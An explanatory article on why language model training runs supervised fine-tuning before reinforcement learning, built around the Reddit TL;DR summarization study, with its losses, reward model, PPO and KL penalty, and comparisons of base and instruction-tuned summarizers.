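# Why supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning: from fluent text to good summaries

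## Base models, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one summarization task

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a short word or a fragment of a longer one), given the text before it. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. This produces a *base model*, which writes fluently but only continues text, and a plausible continuation may not be a good response to a request.

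Two further kinds of training usually follow. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model is trained to reproduce example outputs that people supply. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces outputs, these are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the scores come from a second model trained on human judgments, the method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

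Supervised fine-tuning normally comes before reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (also called RLHF Book) describes this order in the recipe for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern around the time of ChatGPT's release. Much longer recipes from 2026 also follow it, such as the one for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, where general supervised fine-tuning precedes the training of specialized models. Reinforcement learning can in principle start from any model that writes text, including a base model, which raises the question of what the supervised stage is for.

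*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early use of the whole procedure on a single small task, in which OpenAI trained models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. The feedback-trained models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is small by present standards. The procedure is unusually well documented, partly because Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues later rebuilt it publicly and listed more than twenty details that matter in practice in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024).

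### Two collections of texts and summaries

Reddit users often add a summary to a long post, labeled "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The TL;DR dataset collects about three million such posts. Each post's summary is its *reference summary*. Ordinary users wrote these summaries casually, with no instructions about what to include.

Stiennon and colleagues filtered this material by removing nearly 20,000 duplicates, keeping only posts from 29 forums that a general reader can follow, and dropping posts longer than 512 tokens. That left 287,790 posts. They then kept only posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, because length affects how people judge quality and because summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. The final dataset has 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships, and they held back about 5% for checking the models. Reinforcement learning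 needs posts but no reference summaries, so they drew on the larger set for that stage.

One of the posts comes from a 20-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, and they will cycle half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and excited, and asks for tips on what to bring and do. He begins his own TL;DR with "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and then asks the same questions. The summary is slightly odd because a reader who had not seen the post might think that a long relationship had just ended, whereas he wrote that he had had a girlfriend for three years without any actual dating.

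The second dataset, CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM), consists of news articles, which OpenAI describes as more than twice as long as the Reddit posts. Its reference summaries come from the bullet-point "highlights" on the news sites, whose writers often assumed that the reader had already seen the headline. Researchers used this dataset more than TL;DR at the time, but Stiennon and colleagues chose not to use it for training with feedback because copying an article's first three sentences already makes a strong summary, which leaves little for a trained model to improve on. They used it instead to test whether a model that had learned to summarize Reddit posts could also summarize news.

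### From next-token prediction to example summaries

The base models were pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, such a model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because they extend the pattern.

A base model can still write summaries if given the right prompt, which is the text it has to continue. A *zero-shot* prompt sets the task without worked examples, and a *few-shot* prompt includes a few. Stiennon and colleagues filled the space before each post to be summarized with as many pairs of posts and good summaries as would fit. They call this a "zero-shot" baseline, though by the usual definition it is few-shot.

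For supervised fine-tuning they laid out every training text in the same way: the forum, the title, the post, the letters "TL;DR:", and then the reference summary. Write $x$ for the post, $y$ for the summary, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

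The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in the human summary, summed over the tokens and averaged over the dataset $D$. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, one that it gave a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6. Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text, but according to the RLHF Book, fine-tuning usually counts only the tokens of the response, so that the model does not also train on predicting the user's part.

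The models made a single pass, or *epoch*, through the examples. This is very little training compared with pretraining, which used hundreds of billions of tokens. The roughly 117,000 summaries, each at most 48 tokens long, total fewer than six million tokens.

The model also learns when to stop in this pass. Each example ends with a special end-of-text marker. Huang and colleagues warn that a common coding shortcut leaves this marker out of the loss, so the model often keeps writing past the end of the summary.

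For the beach post, the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model produced a summary that opens "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago". It then mentions the beach and includes a question about what to bring and do. The summary has the right form and its facts are correct, but it omits the writer's biggest worry, that this is his first date ever.

### Human comparisons and the reward model

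Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so the next stage estimates one from people's choices. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors as labelers. For each post, a labeler compared two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how confident they were. Labelers judged each summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. To put themselves in that reader's position, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post.

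The scoring model will learn about the kinds of summary in its training data and few others, so the source of those summaries matters. The first batches contained 5,404 pairs comparing a reference summary with a sample from an early supervised model with 750 million parameters, and 5,386 pairs comparing two samples from that model. Stiennon and colleagues then alternated between collecting labels and retraining, adding samples from newer models, and ended with 64,832 comparisons. Their breakdown by source implies that more than three quarters of the pairs contain only reference summaries and samples from supervised models, with none from a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

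The *reward model* turns these choices into a score. It starts as a copy of the supervised model with one new layer on top, which outputs a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$ for a post and a summary. If $y^{+}$ is the summary that the labeler preferred and $y^{-}$ the other one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^{+}) - r_\phi(x,y^{-})\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

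The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first summary. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the labeler chose the first summary and 2.13 if the labeler chose the second. Training to reduce this loss therefore raises the score of the chosen summary relative to the other.

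The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues afterwards shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. A positive score thus means that the reward model rates a summary as better than a typical reference summary.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last stage, proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the supervised model, now called the *policy* because it chooses tokens. In each round, the policy summarizes a batch of posts, 256 for the larger model and 512 for the smaller. The reward model scores each summary once, at the end. Another network, the *value function*, estimates at every token how much reward the finished summary will earn. PPO makes tokens more probable when the result is better than the estimate and less probable when it is worse. It also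 limits how much each update can change the policy, which is why it is called "proximal".

A run consists of one million summaries, so each post in the larger pool appears three or four times. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days.

The policy does not receive the reward model's score as it stands. The full reward is

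$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. In words: take the score, then subtract a charge that grows with how much more probable this summary has become than it was under the supervised model. The difference in brackets is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, this log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the name *KL penalty*.

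In the main runs $\beta$ was 0.05, which makes the penalty for departing from the supervised model weak. Suppose the policy gives each token of a 40-token summary about 1.65 times the probability that the supervised model gave it. The log ratio is 0.5 per token and 20 for the whole summary, so the penalty is 1 point of reward. The summary has become nearly half a billion times as probable, yet a one-point difference in reward corresponds to odds of only 2.7 to 1 that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary. The penalty is large enough to rule out only summaries to which the supervised model gave almost no probability.

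Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring when it might otherwise collapse onto one way of writing. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, since the reward model's scores are unreliable for other kinds. Lambert adds, more generally, that a language model starts reinforcement learning with a great deal of competence that careless optimization could destroy, unlike the random policies that typically start training in games or robotics.

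After this stage, the larger model's summary of the beach post begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach". A request for tips follows, and the summary also includes the poster's nerves and excitement. Stiennon and colleagues chose the post because it is short, so the three summaries illustrate the stages but are not evidence about quality in general.

### How researchers score the outputs

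The main measure in this work is the share of posts for which labelers prefer the model's summary to the reference. It is direct but expensive. The older automatic measure, *ROUGE*, counts the words a summary shares with its reference; variants count shared pairs of adjacent words or measure the longest sequence of words the two have in common. On the beach post, the phrase "going to the beach" raises the supervised model's score because it appears word for word in the reference, but the feedback model gets no credit for "cycling", which is true and useful but absent from the reference.

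Mathematics and programming allow a stricter test, since an answer is right or wrong. There researchers report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. This gap matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reward outputs that the policy samples. For summaries, which have no single correct answer, a closely related idea is *best-of-N*, which means sampling $N$ summaries and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest.

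How much probability the starting policy already gives to good outputs is its *coverage*. (The labelers in the Reddit study rated "coverage" as well, in a different sense: how much of the post's important information a summary includes.)

### Four roles for the supervised model

The supervised model is used in four ways. It generated the first samples that labelers compared, which largely determined the kind of summary the reward model was trained to score. The reward model and the policy were both initialized from it, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference for the KL penalty. The value function also derives from it indirectly, through the reward model. Every network used during PPO therefore comes from the supervised model, which was trained in one short pass over Reddit users' own summaries.

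The formulas do not require a supervised model in any of the four roles. The reward-model loss needs pairs of summaries, which a base model can write with a few-shot prompt. The penalty needs a fixed reference model, which could be the base model. The policy could also start from the base model; reinforcement learning that does this, with no supervised stage in between, is called *direct RL*. Because these choices are independent, experiments are harder to interpret than they look. A researcher who starts the policy from a base model but scores its summaries with a reward model built from a supervised model has removed the supervised stage from one role and kept it in another. Which of the four roles, if any, need a supervised model in practice?

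## Why fluent text is not the same as a good summary

Whether any of the four roles needs a supervised model depends on what a base model lacks when asked for a summary. Base models are usually fluent. They already wrote readable English in 2020, but their summaries often missed the point of the text or turned into something other than a summary.

### What human judges score

Stiennon and colleagues asked their labelers to compare two summaries first on how well they captured the essence of the post, then on clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. This order was rough, with no fixed rule for trading one quality against another. Labelers also rated single summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales.

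| Scale | What the labeler asks | What earns a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the summary include the post's important information? | It lacks at least one piece needed to understand the situation |
| Accuracy | Do its facts match the post? | It makes at least one substantial claim that the post lacks or contradicts |
| Coherence | Is it easy to understand on its own? | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to follow |
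| Overall quality | How well does it represent the post? | It is acceptable but leaves much room for improvement |

Even one small unsupported statement limits the accuracy score to 5. Fluency counts only as part of coherence, where, under the instructions, being understandable matters more than correct grammar. By this standard, a good summary covers the important information, contains nothing false, and makes sense to someone who has read nothing else.

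All the models that Stiennon and colleagues rated this way scored high on coherence, on both Reddit posts and news articles. Coverage was the scale that rose and fell with overall quality across models.

The scales can also favor different summaries. In one Reddit post, a woman was dreading a trip to look at wedding dresses. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she feared she would break down in front of her future mother-in-law. She was also struggling to get her bridal party together. One summary mentioned both the dresses and the bridal party, but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try dresses on. The other correctly reported her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, but left out everything else. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair because labelers disagreed about it, so it doesn't show how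 often such hard choices arise.

Other researchers use *faithfulness* to mean much the same as accuracy, and *relevance*, *informativeness* or *completeness* for something close to coverage. Separate scores are useful because a single overall judgment can hide factual errors. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), a ChatGPT model comparing overall quality rated summaries from ordinary supervised fine-tuning above those from a method aimed at factual consistency. The paper explains this as a trade-off between consistency and style, in which overall judgments may neglect the facts.

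### The task gap and the quality gap

A model can fail to summarize an article at all (the *task gap*), for instance by continuing the article or asking a question about it. It can also write a poor summary (the *quality gap*). The two gaps have separate names because they may need different remedies.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) includes an example with both a factual error and text that doesn't belong in a summary. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, was asked to summarize in three sentences a Daily Mail article about a pink Hermès Birkin handbag on sale for £140,000. The first sentence calls the bag the most expensive handbag in the world, which contradicts the article. The second covers the bag's exclusivity and its value as an investment, and the third names a sports car that the same money would buy. The output then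 continues in a new paragraph with "What is the main idea of the article?"

Every sentence in this output is fluent, but the false claim about the price is an example of the quality gap. The stray question is an example of the task gap, because the model kept writing after its three sentences, as though the article were part of a reading exercise.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same request to an *instruction-tuned* version of GPT-3. Instruction-tuned models are trained further, by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both, to carry out written requests. This model's summary is dry but correct. It includes the color, the price and the rubies, and describes the bag as a collector's item and an investment.

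The reference summary is arguably worse than the instruction-tuned model's. It begins with a "rare tote", never gives the price, and doesn't mention Hermès until the last sentence, which says that Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham are fans of the brand. A model fine-tuned on CNN/DM learns to write summaries like this one.

### Why likelihood training leaves both gaps

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both raise the probability, or *likelihood*, that a model assigns to text people wrote. On a web page, a summary might follow an article and a request for one, but so might another exercise or a reader's comment. A base model gives some probability to each of these, so it may respond to the request with fluent text that isn't a summary.

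The gap can be wide and still take little training to close. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, with their instruction-tuned versions on a general set of requests. The base models won only 2.4% and 4.7% of the comparisons. Training them on the responses alone, without the requests, raised their win rates to about 43%. Apparently the models could already connect requests to responses, and mostly needed to learn what kind of text to produce.

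Stiennon and colleagues give several causes for the quality gap. One is that the loss treats important and trivial errors alike. Suppose the human summary gives the price as £140,000, and the model gives 10% probability to that figure and 90% to £14,000. The loss is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.3. Now suppose the human wrote "costly", and the model gives 10% to "costly" and 90% to "expensive". The loss is again 2.3, though only the first mistake would misinform a reader. A summary's accuracy often depends on a few tokens, while most of the others carry grammar and phrasing. A model that writes fluently can therefore reach a low average loss and still get those few tokens wrong.

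Another cause is that the model imitates weak examples along with strong ones. For a given post $x$, let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a human writer produces the summary $y$. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how much human summaries vary, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence reaches zero only when the model's probabilities equal the human ones. So if three in ten writers leave out the main point of a post, a perfectly trained model also leaves it out in three in ten samples.

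Choosing the most probable token at every step, as Stiennon and colleagues did in their final evaluations, can help when careless writers make different mistakes. It does not help with a mistake that most writers share, and may make it more frequent. Some datasets do have common mistakes. For 20 of the 143 CNN/DM articles that Stiennon and colleagues examined, labelers rated the article's first three sentences at least three points above the reference summary. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

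The last cause is that the model learns to predict the next token after words a person wrote, but when it writes a summary, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Suppose it has a 1% chance at each token of producing something no human writer would. This adds only about 0.01 per token to the loss, yet about a third of 40-token summaries will contain at least one such error ($1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$). After an error, the model is continuing text unlike its training data, so further errors become more likely. Searching for the most probable whole sequence often improves quality, but according to Stiennon and colleagues it can also produce repetition.

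### Ten models on news articles

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 100 articles from CNN/DM and 100 from XSUM, a collection of BBC articles whose reference summaries are the bold text at the top of each page. Three crowd workers marked each summary as faithful or not and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The researchers left out fluency because they found the outputs mostly fluent.

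All ten models wrote summaries with five examples in the prompt. Only the six from OpenAI, three sizes of GPT-3 and three instruction-tuned counterparts, also did so zero-shot. These are some of the CNN/DM results:

| Model | Examples in prompt | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350M | 0 | 0.29 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 0 | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350M | 0 | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
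| Instruction-tuned, 175B | 0 | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 5 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Reference summaries | – | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |

Without examples, the largest base GPT-3 model did worse on every measure than an instruction-tuned model one five-hundredth its size. Zhang and colleagues report that it often ignored the instruction and generated irrelevant content. Five examples in the prompt removed most of its disadvantage, raising faithfulness to 0.99, coherence to 3.95 and relevance to 4.34. They also raised the smallest GPT-3 model's faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.86. Because the examples taught GPT-3 no new facts and did not change its parameters, much of the zero-shot deficit must have come from failing to follow the task.

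On XSUM, the examples made summaries more coherent but less faithful. The largest base model's coherence rose from 2.78 to 4.69, while its faithfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.69. For the largest instruction-tuned model, coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83 and faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Raters judged only 37% of the XSUM reference summaries faithful, probably because the usual version of the dataset removes the bold opening from the article, so any detail found only there looks invented. The models picked up the form of these references along with their unsupported claims. Pegasus, an older summarizer fine-tuned on the dataset, also scored high on coherence (4.73) and low on faithfulness (0.57).

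These results show that training after pretraining made a large difference. They do not show how much of it came from supervised fine-tuning, because Zhang and colleagues did not know exactly how OpenAI had trained the instruction-tuned models. The researchers suggest three possible explanations for the improvement: better example summaries, learning from human feedback, and training on many tasks at once.

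In the same study, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarize some of the articles. On average, judges liked these summaries as much as those of the largest instruction-tuned model. One judge had also been one of the writers. This person wrote largely in their own words and the model copied much more, yet they preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. One person is weak evidence, but it suggests that people do not always write the kind of summary they would choose, and in supervised fine-tuning a model learns only from what they write.

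### Probable summaries and preferred summaries

If likelihood captured quality, the more probable of two summaries would usually be the better one. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on pairs in which both summaries came from the same model. They counted how often a labeler preferred the summary with the higher log probability under a supervised model, and did the same for some other ways of picking the better summary. Picking at random would match the labeler 50% of the time.

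| Model that wrote both summaries | Log probability, 1.3B supervised | Log probability, 6.7B supervised | Picking the longer summary | 6.7B reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 58.7% | 61.9% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised | 54.5% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B human feedback | 48.0% | 47.3% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

Labelers agree with one another only 60 to 71% of the time, so the ceiling on accuracy is well below 100%. Relative to that ceiling, log probability carries some information about the weakest model's summaries and less about the larger supervised model's. For the feedback model's summaries, it is indistinguishable from chance, given a standard error of about two points. Using a larger supervised model to compute the probabilities helped in only one of the three cases.

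Length accounts for part of the disagreement. Each additional token lowers a summary's total log probability, so the shorter summary scored higher in 70 to 74% of pairs, whereas labelers leaned slightly toward the longer one. On two of the three sets, choosing the longer summary matched labelers' choices more often than choosing the one with the higher log probability.

Word overlap with a human summary has a similar weakness. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned several models to summarize across languages. Some, including Llama-2-7B, scored higher than zero-shot GPT-4 on ROUGE, which measures this overlap, but lower on coherence and relevance when GPT-4o rated the summaries.

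*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for models that read long documents, replaced ROUGE with a score that separates content from fluency. GPT-4o checks which claims in the human summary also appear in the model's, and whether the human summary supports each of the model's sentences. *HELMET* multiplies this content score by 1 if the text is fluent and by 0 if it is not, so fluent text with none of the right content still scores 0. On summaries of novels, with the longest inputs, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o had nearly equal ROUGE scores of 17.3 and 17.0, but they scored 15.3 and 32.9 on the new measure.

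### Newer base models

Not all newer base models share GPT-3's zero-shot failures. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 general-purpose models of under four billion parameters on 2,000 news articles, with no examples in the prompt. Five of the models came in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

The table below gives two automatic scores for each pair. *BertScore* measures how close a summary is in meaning to a reference, on a scale up to 100. *Factual consistency* is the share of summaries that a separate detection model classified as consistent with the article.

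| Model | BertScore, base | BertScore, tuned | Factual consistency, base | Factual consistency, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 68.9 | 68.4 | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 71.4 | 71.4 | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 67.8 | 67.9 | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 60.2 | 72.2 | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 64.3 | 74.4 | 95.2% | 94.7% |

Instruction tuning hardly changed the BertScore of Qwen2 and InternLM2. All five base models were more factually consistent than their tuned versions. Llama3.2 was the exception on BertScore, gaining 10 to 12 points from tuning. Xu and colleagues found that its base versions included too many details, which is a problem of summary quality because the models failed to select what to include. Older base models such as GPT-Neo, from 2021, scored below 60 and sometimes repeated themselves.

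The study probably makes the base models look better than they would in use, for two reasons. Xu and colleagues stopped each output at the first line break and deleted incomplete sentences. This would have removed the stray question from GPT-3's handbag summary, so the study provides little evidence about whether base models stop at the right point. Automatic scores can also understate a difference that people notice. Six people rated the relevance of summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 5. The base Llama3.2-3B averaged 2.08 and the tuned version averaged 4.23. The base Qwen2-0.5B, a sixth of the size, averaged 3.17. The raters did not see base and tuned versions of the same Qwen2 model, so the claim that tuning made little difference for Qwen2 depends on the automatic scores.

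Outside summarization, the results are mixed. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested six model families on their knowledge of real-world statistics. In every family, the tuned version did at least as well as the base version, and on some tasks tuning raised the score from zero.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) is more favorable to base models. The base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B solved about 98% of a set of school mathematics problems at least once in 20 attempts, without examples. A three-billion-parameter Llama base model solved 57% without examples and 74% with them. On medical calculations with one example in the prompt, every base model except the smallest beat its tuned counterpart. Results over 20 attempts show what a model can produce, but a person asking for a summary usually gets one attempt.

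Yen and colleagues found that zero-shot prompts led to inconsistent output formats, especially from base models, and that adding two examples to the prompt significantly improved the results of both base and tuned models.

Changes in pretraining may explain why some newer base models do so well. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test base models, notes that pretraining sometimes ends with *mid-training* on a smaller, typically specialized dataset. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) say in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they mixed instruction data into pretraining. This may be why the Qwen2 pairs scored alike, though Xu and colleagues did not test it.

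Recent collections also contain text written by earlier language models. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), OpenAI's davinci-002 was the last model without such text in its training data. Pretraining on chatbot answers from the web teaches a model some of what it would otherwise learn in a supervised stage. In the same benchmark, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the style of human writing. The closely related Llama 3.2 models were among the weaker recent summarizers in the small-model study, so a human-like style evidently does not guarantee a good choice of content.

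Skills that a model does not learn in pretraining may be hard to add afterward. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model pretrained only on error-free math solutions had not learned to correct errors. Fine-tuning could not add this skill unless it ran for about as long as pretraining had. The paper recommends that pretraining include, from an early stage, questions that require retrieval and several steps of reasoning. Its evidence does not concern summaries, but if a model summarizes poorly because it reads poorly, and not because it misunderstands the request, a short supervised stage may help little.

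### The quality gap after further training

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write summaries more reliably than it teaches the model to write good ones. In *TrueBrief* (2026), a language model judged summaries from fine-tuned models of three sizes. Fluency scores rose with model size from 3.91 to 4.23 to 4.72, while completeness scores rose from 2.54 to 3.15 to 3.52. Even the largest model scored lower on completeness than the smallest did on fluency.

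A similar difference remains in much stronger models. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five leading models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included long Chinese fiction, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and European Union law. Human raters, who did not know which summaries came from people, ranked the human summary above each model's in 66 to 90% of comparisons. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher than the human summaries on coherence.

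This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that judges liked freelancers' and a model's news summaries equally. Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall preference mixes fluency with content, which makes the models look better than they are. That can't fully explain the conflict, because their own raters also rated the human summaries higher on overall quality. The material probably matters too, because summarizing a legal text or a long work of fiction requires more selection than summarizing a short news article, and polished sentences do less to make up for a poor choice of content.

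## The case that reinforcement learning needs a supervised start

Reinforcement learning could in principle close both the task gap and the quality gap, because a reward can penalize a stray question as easily as a wrong price. Defenders of the supervised stage accept this, but argue that a policy which rarely writes a usable summary gives reinforcement learning too few good examples to learn from. They see training on example summaries as an efficient and reliable way to fix this.

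### From headlines to InstructGPT

The argument predates today's base models. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to write a headline of about ten words from the first sentence of a news article. The reward was ROUGE-2, the share of adjacent word pairs in the human headline that also appear in the model's. They could not get REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, to converge in a reasonable time when the network started with random parameters.

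With a vocabulary of 6,828 words, there are about $10^{38}$ possible ten-word headlines. ROUGE-2 gives partial credit for word pairs shared with the human headline, but only about one random headline in 600,000 would share any. Nearly every random sample therefore scores zero, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

The MIXER method first trains the network on human headlines with the usual next-word loss. On one dataset, a trained network effectively chose among about 50 words at each step, compared with about 10,000 for an untrained one. Over ten words, that cuts the effective number of candidate sequences from $10^{40}$ to $10^{17}$. MIXER then uses reinforcement learning for the last two or three words of each headline, extending it a few words at a time until it covers the whole headline. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 with supervised training alone to 16.22 with MIXER.

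This is good evidence that reinforcement learning cannot teach an untrained network to write. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning would fail on a base model, because the network that failed had not been trained on any text and would have had to learn grammar from the reward.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT by training GPT-3 in the same stages as in the Reddit work, but on a wide range of requests. The supervised dataset had about 13,000 prompts. The paper mostly follows the earlier work on summarization and gives little explicit argument for the supervised stage, apart from one practical reason. People seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so labelers had to write the first prompts. Customers then tried the early supervised models, and their requests became the main source of prompts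 for later training.

Supervised fine-tuning also took little compute. For the largest model, it used about a twelfth as much as reinforcement learning and about 0.13% as much as pretraining, so even a modest benefit would justify it.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training methods, that reinforcement learning without demonstrations often needs extensive exploration. Summarization researchers still do supervised fine-tuning first. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with PPO on the TL;DR posts, and its policies start from a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-1B, a small open model.

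### Search

Reinforcement learning learns only from outputs that the policy samples. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 2% of a base model's summaries are acceptable and that supervised fine-tuning raises the share to 40%. If the policy writes eight summaries of a post, the chance that at least one is acceptable is

$$1-0.98^8 \approx 15\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-0.60^8 \approx 98\%$$

The base model would produce no acceptable summary for about six posts in seven. An update on those posts can only favor the least bad of the unacceptable summaries.

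A demonstration avoids the search by supplying a good output directly. Jiang and colleagues make this precise by writing supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning. Take a single human summary $y^{*}$, and a reward of 1 for reproducing it exactly and 0 for anything else. The average reinforcement learning update, compared with the supervised one, is

$$\text{RL: } \pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{SFT: } \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)$$

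Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning push the parameters in the same direction, but the reinforcement learning update is smaller by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)$, the probability that the policy writes the summary $y^{*}$. If the model gives each of 40 tokens a probability of 0.2, that probability is about $10^{-28}$. Sampling would almost never find the summary, while supervised fine-tuning learns from it on the first pass, without the update being scaled down by this factor.

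Real rewards are much more forgiving than this. Many summaries of a post are acceptable, and a reward model gives intermediate scores to mediocre summaries, so the policy can improve gradually. A run also has far more than eight samples. Over the one million summaries in one of Stiennon and colleagues' runs, a policy that stayed at 2% acceptable summaries would still write 20,000 of them, and in practice the share should rise as training reinforces them. If only one summary in 100 million were acceptable, the same run would probably contain none. The search argument is therefore very strong when good outputs are almost absent, but much weaker when they are just uncommon.

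### The anchor

The KL penalty ties the policy to a reference model, which is usually the starting policy. For a single post, write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting policy gives to summary $y$, and $r(y)$ for its reward. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To find the best possible policy, define a new distribution that multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1:

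$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective makes $\pi_0$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the optimum.

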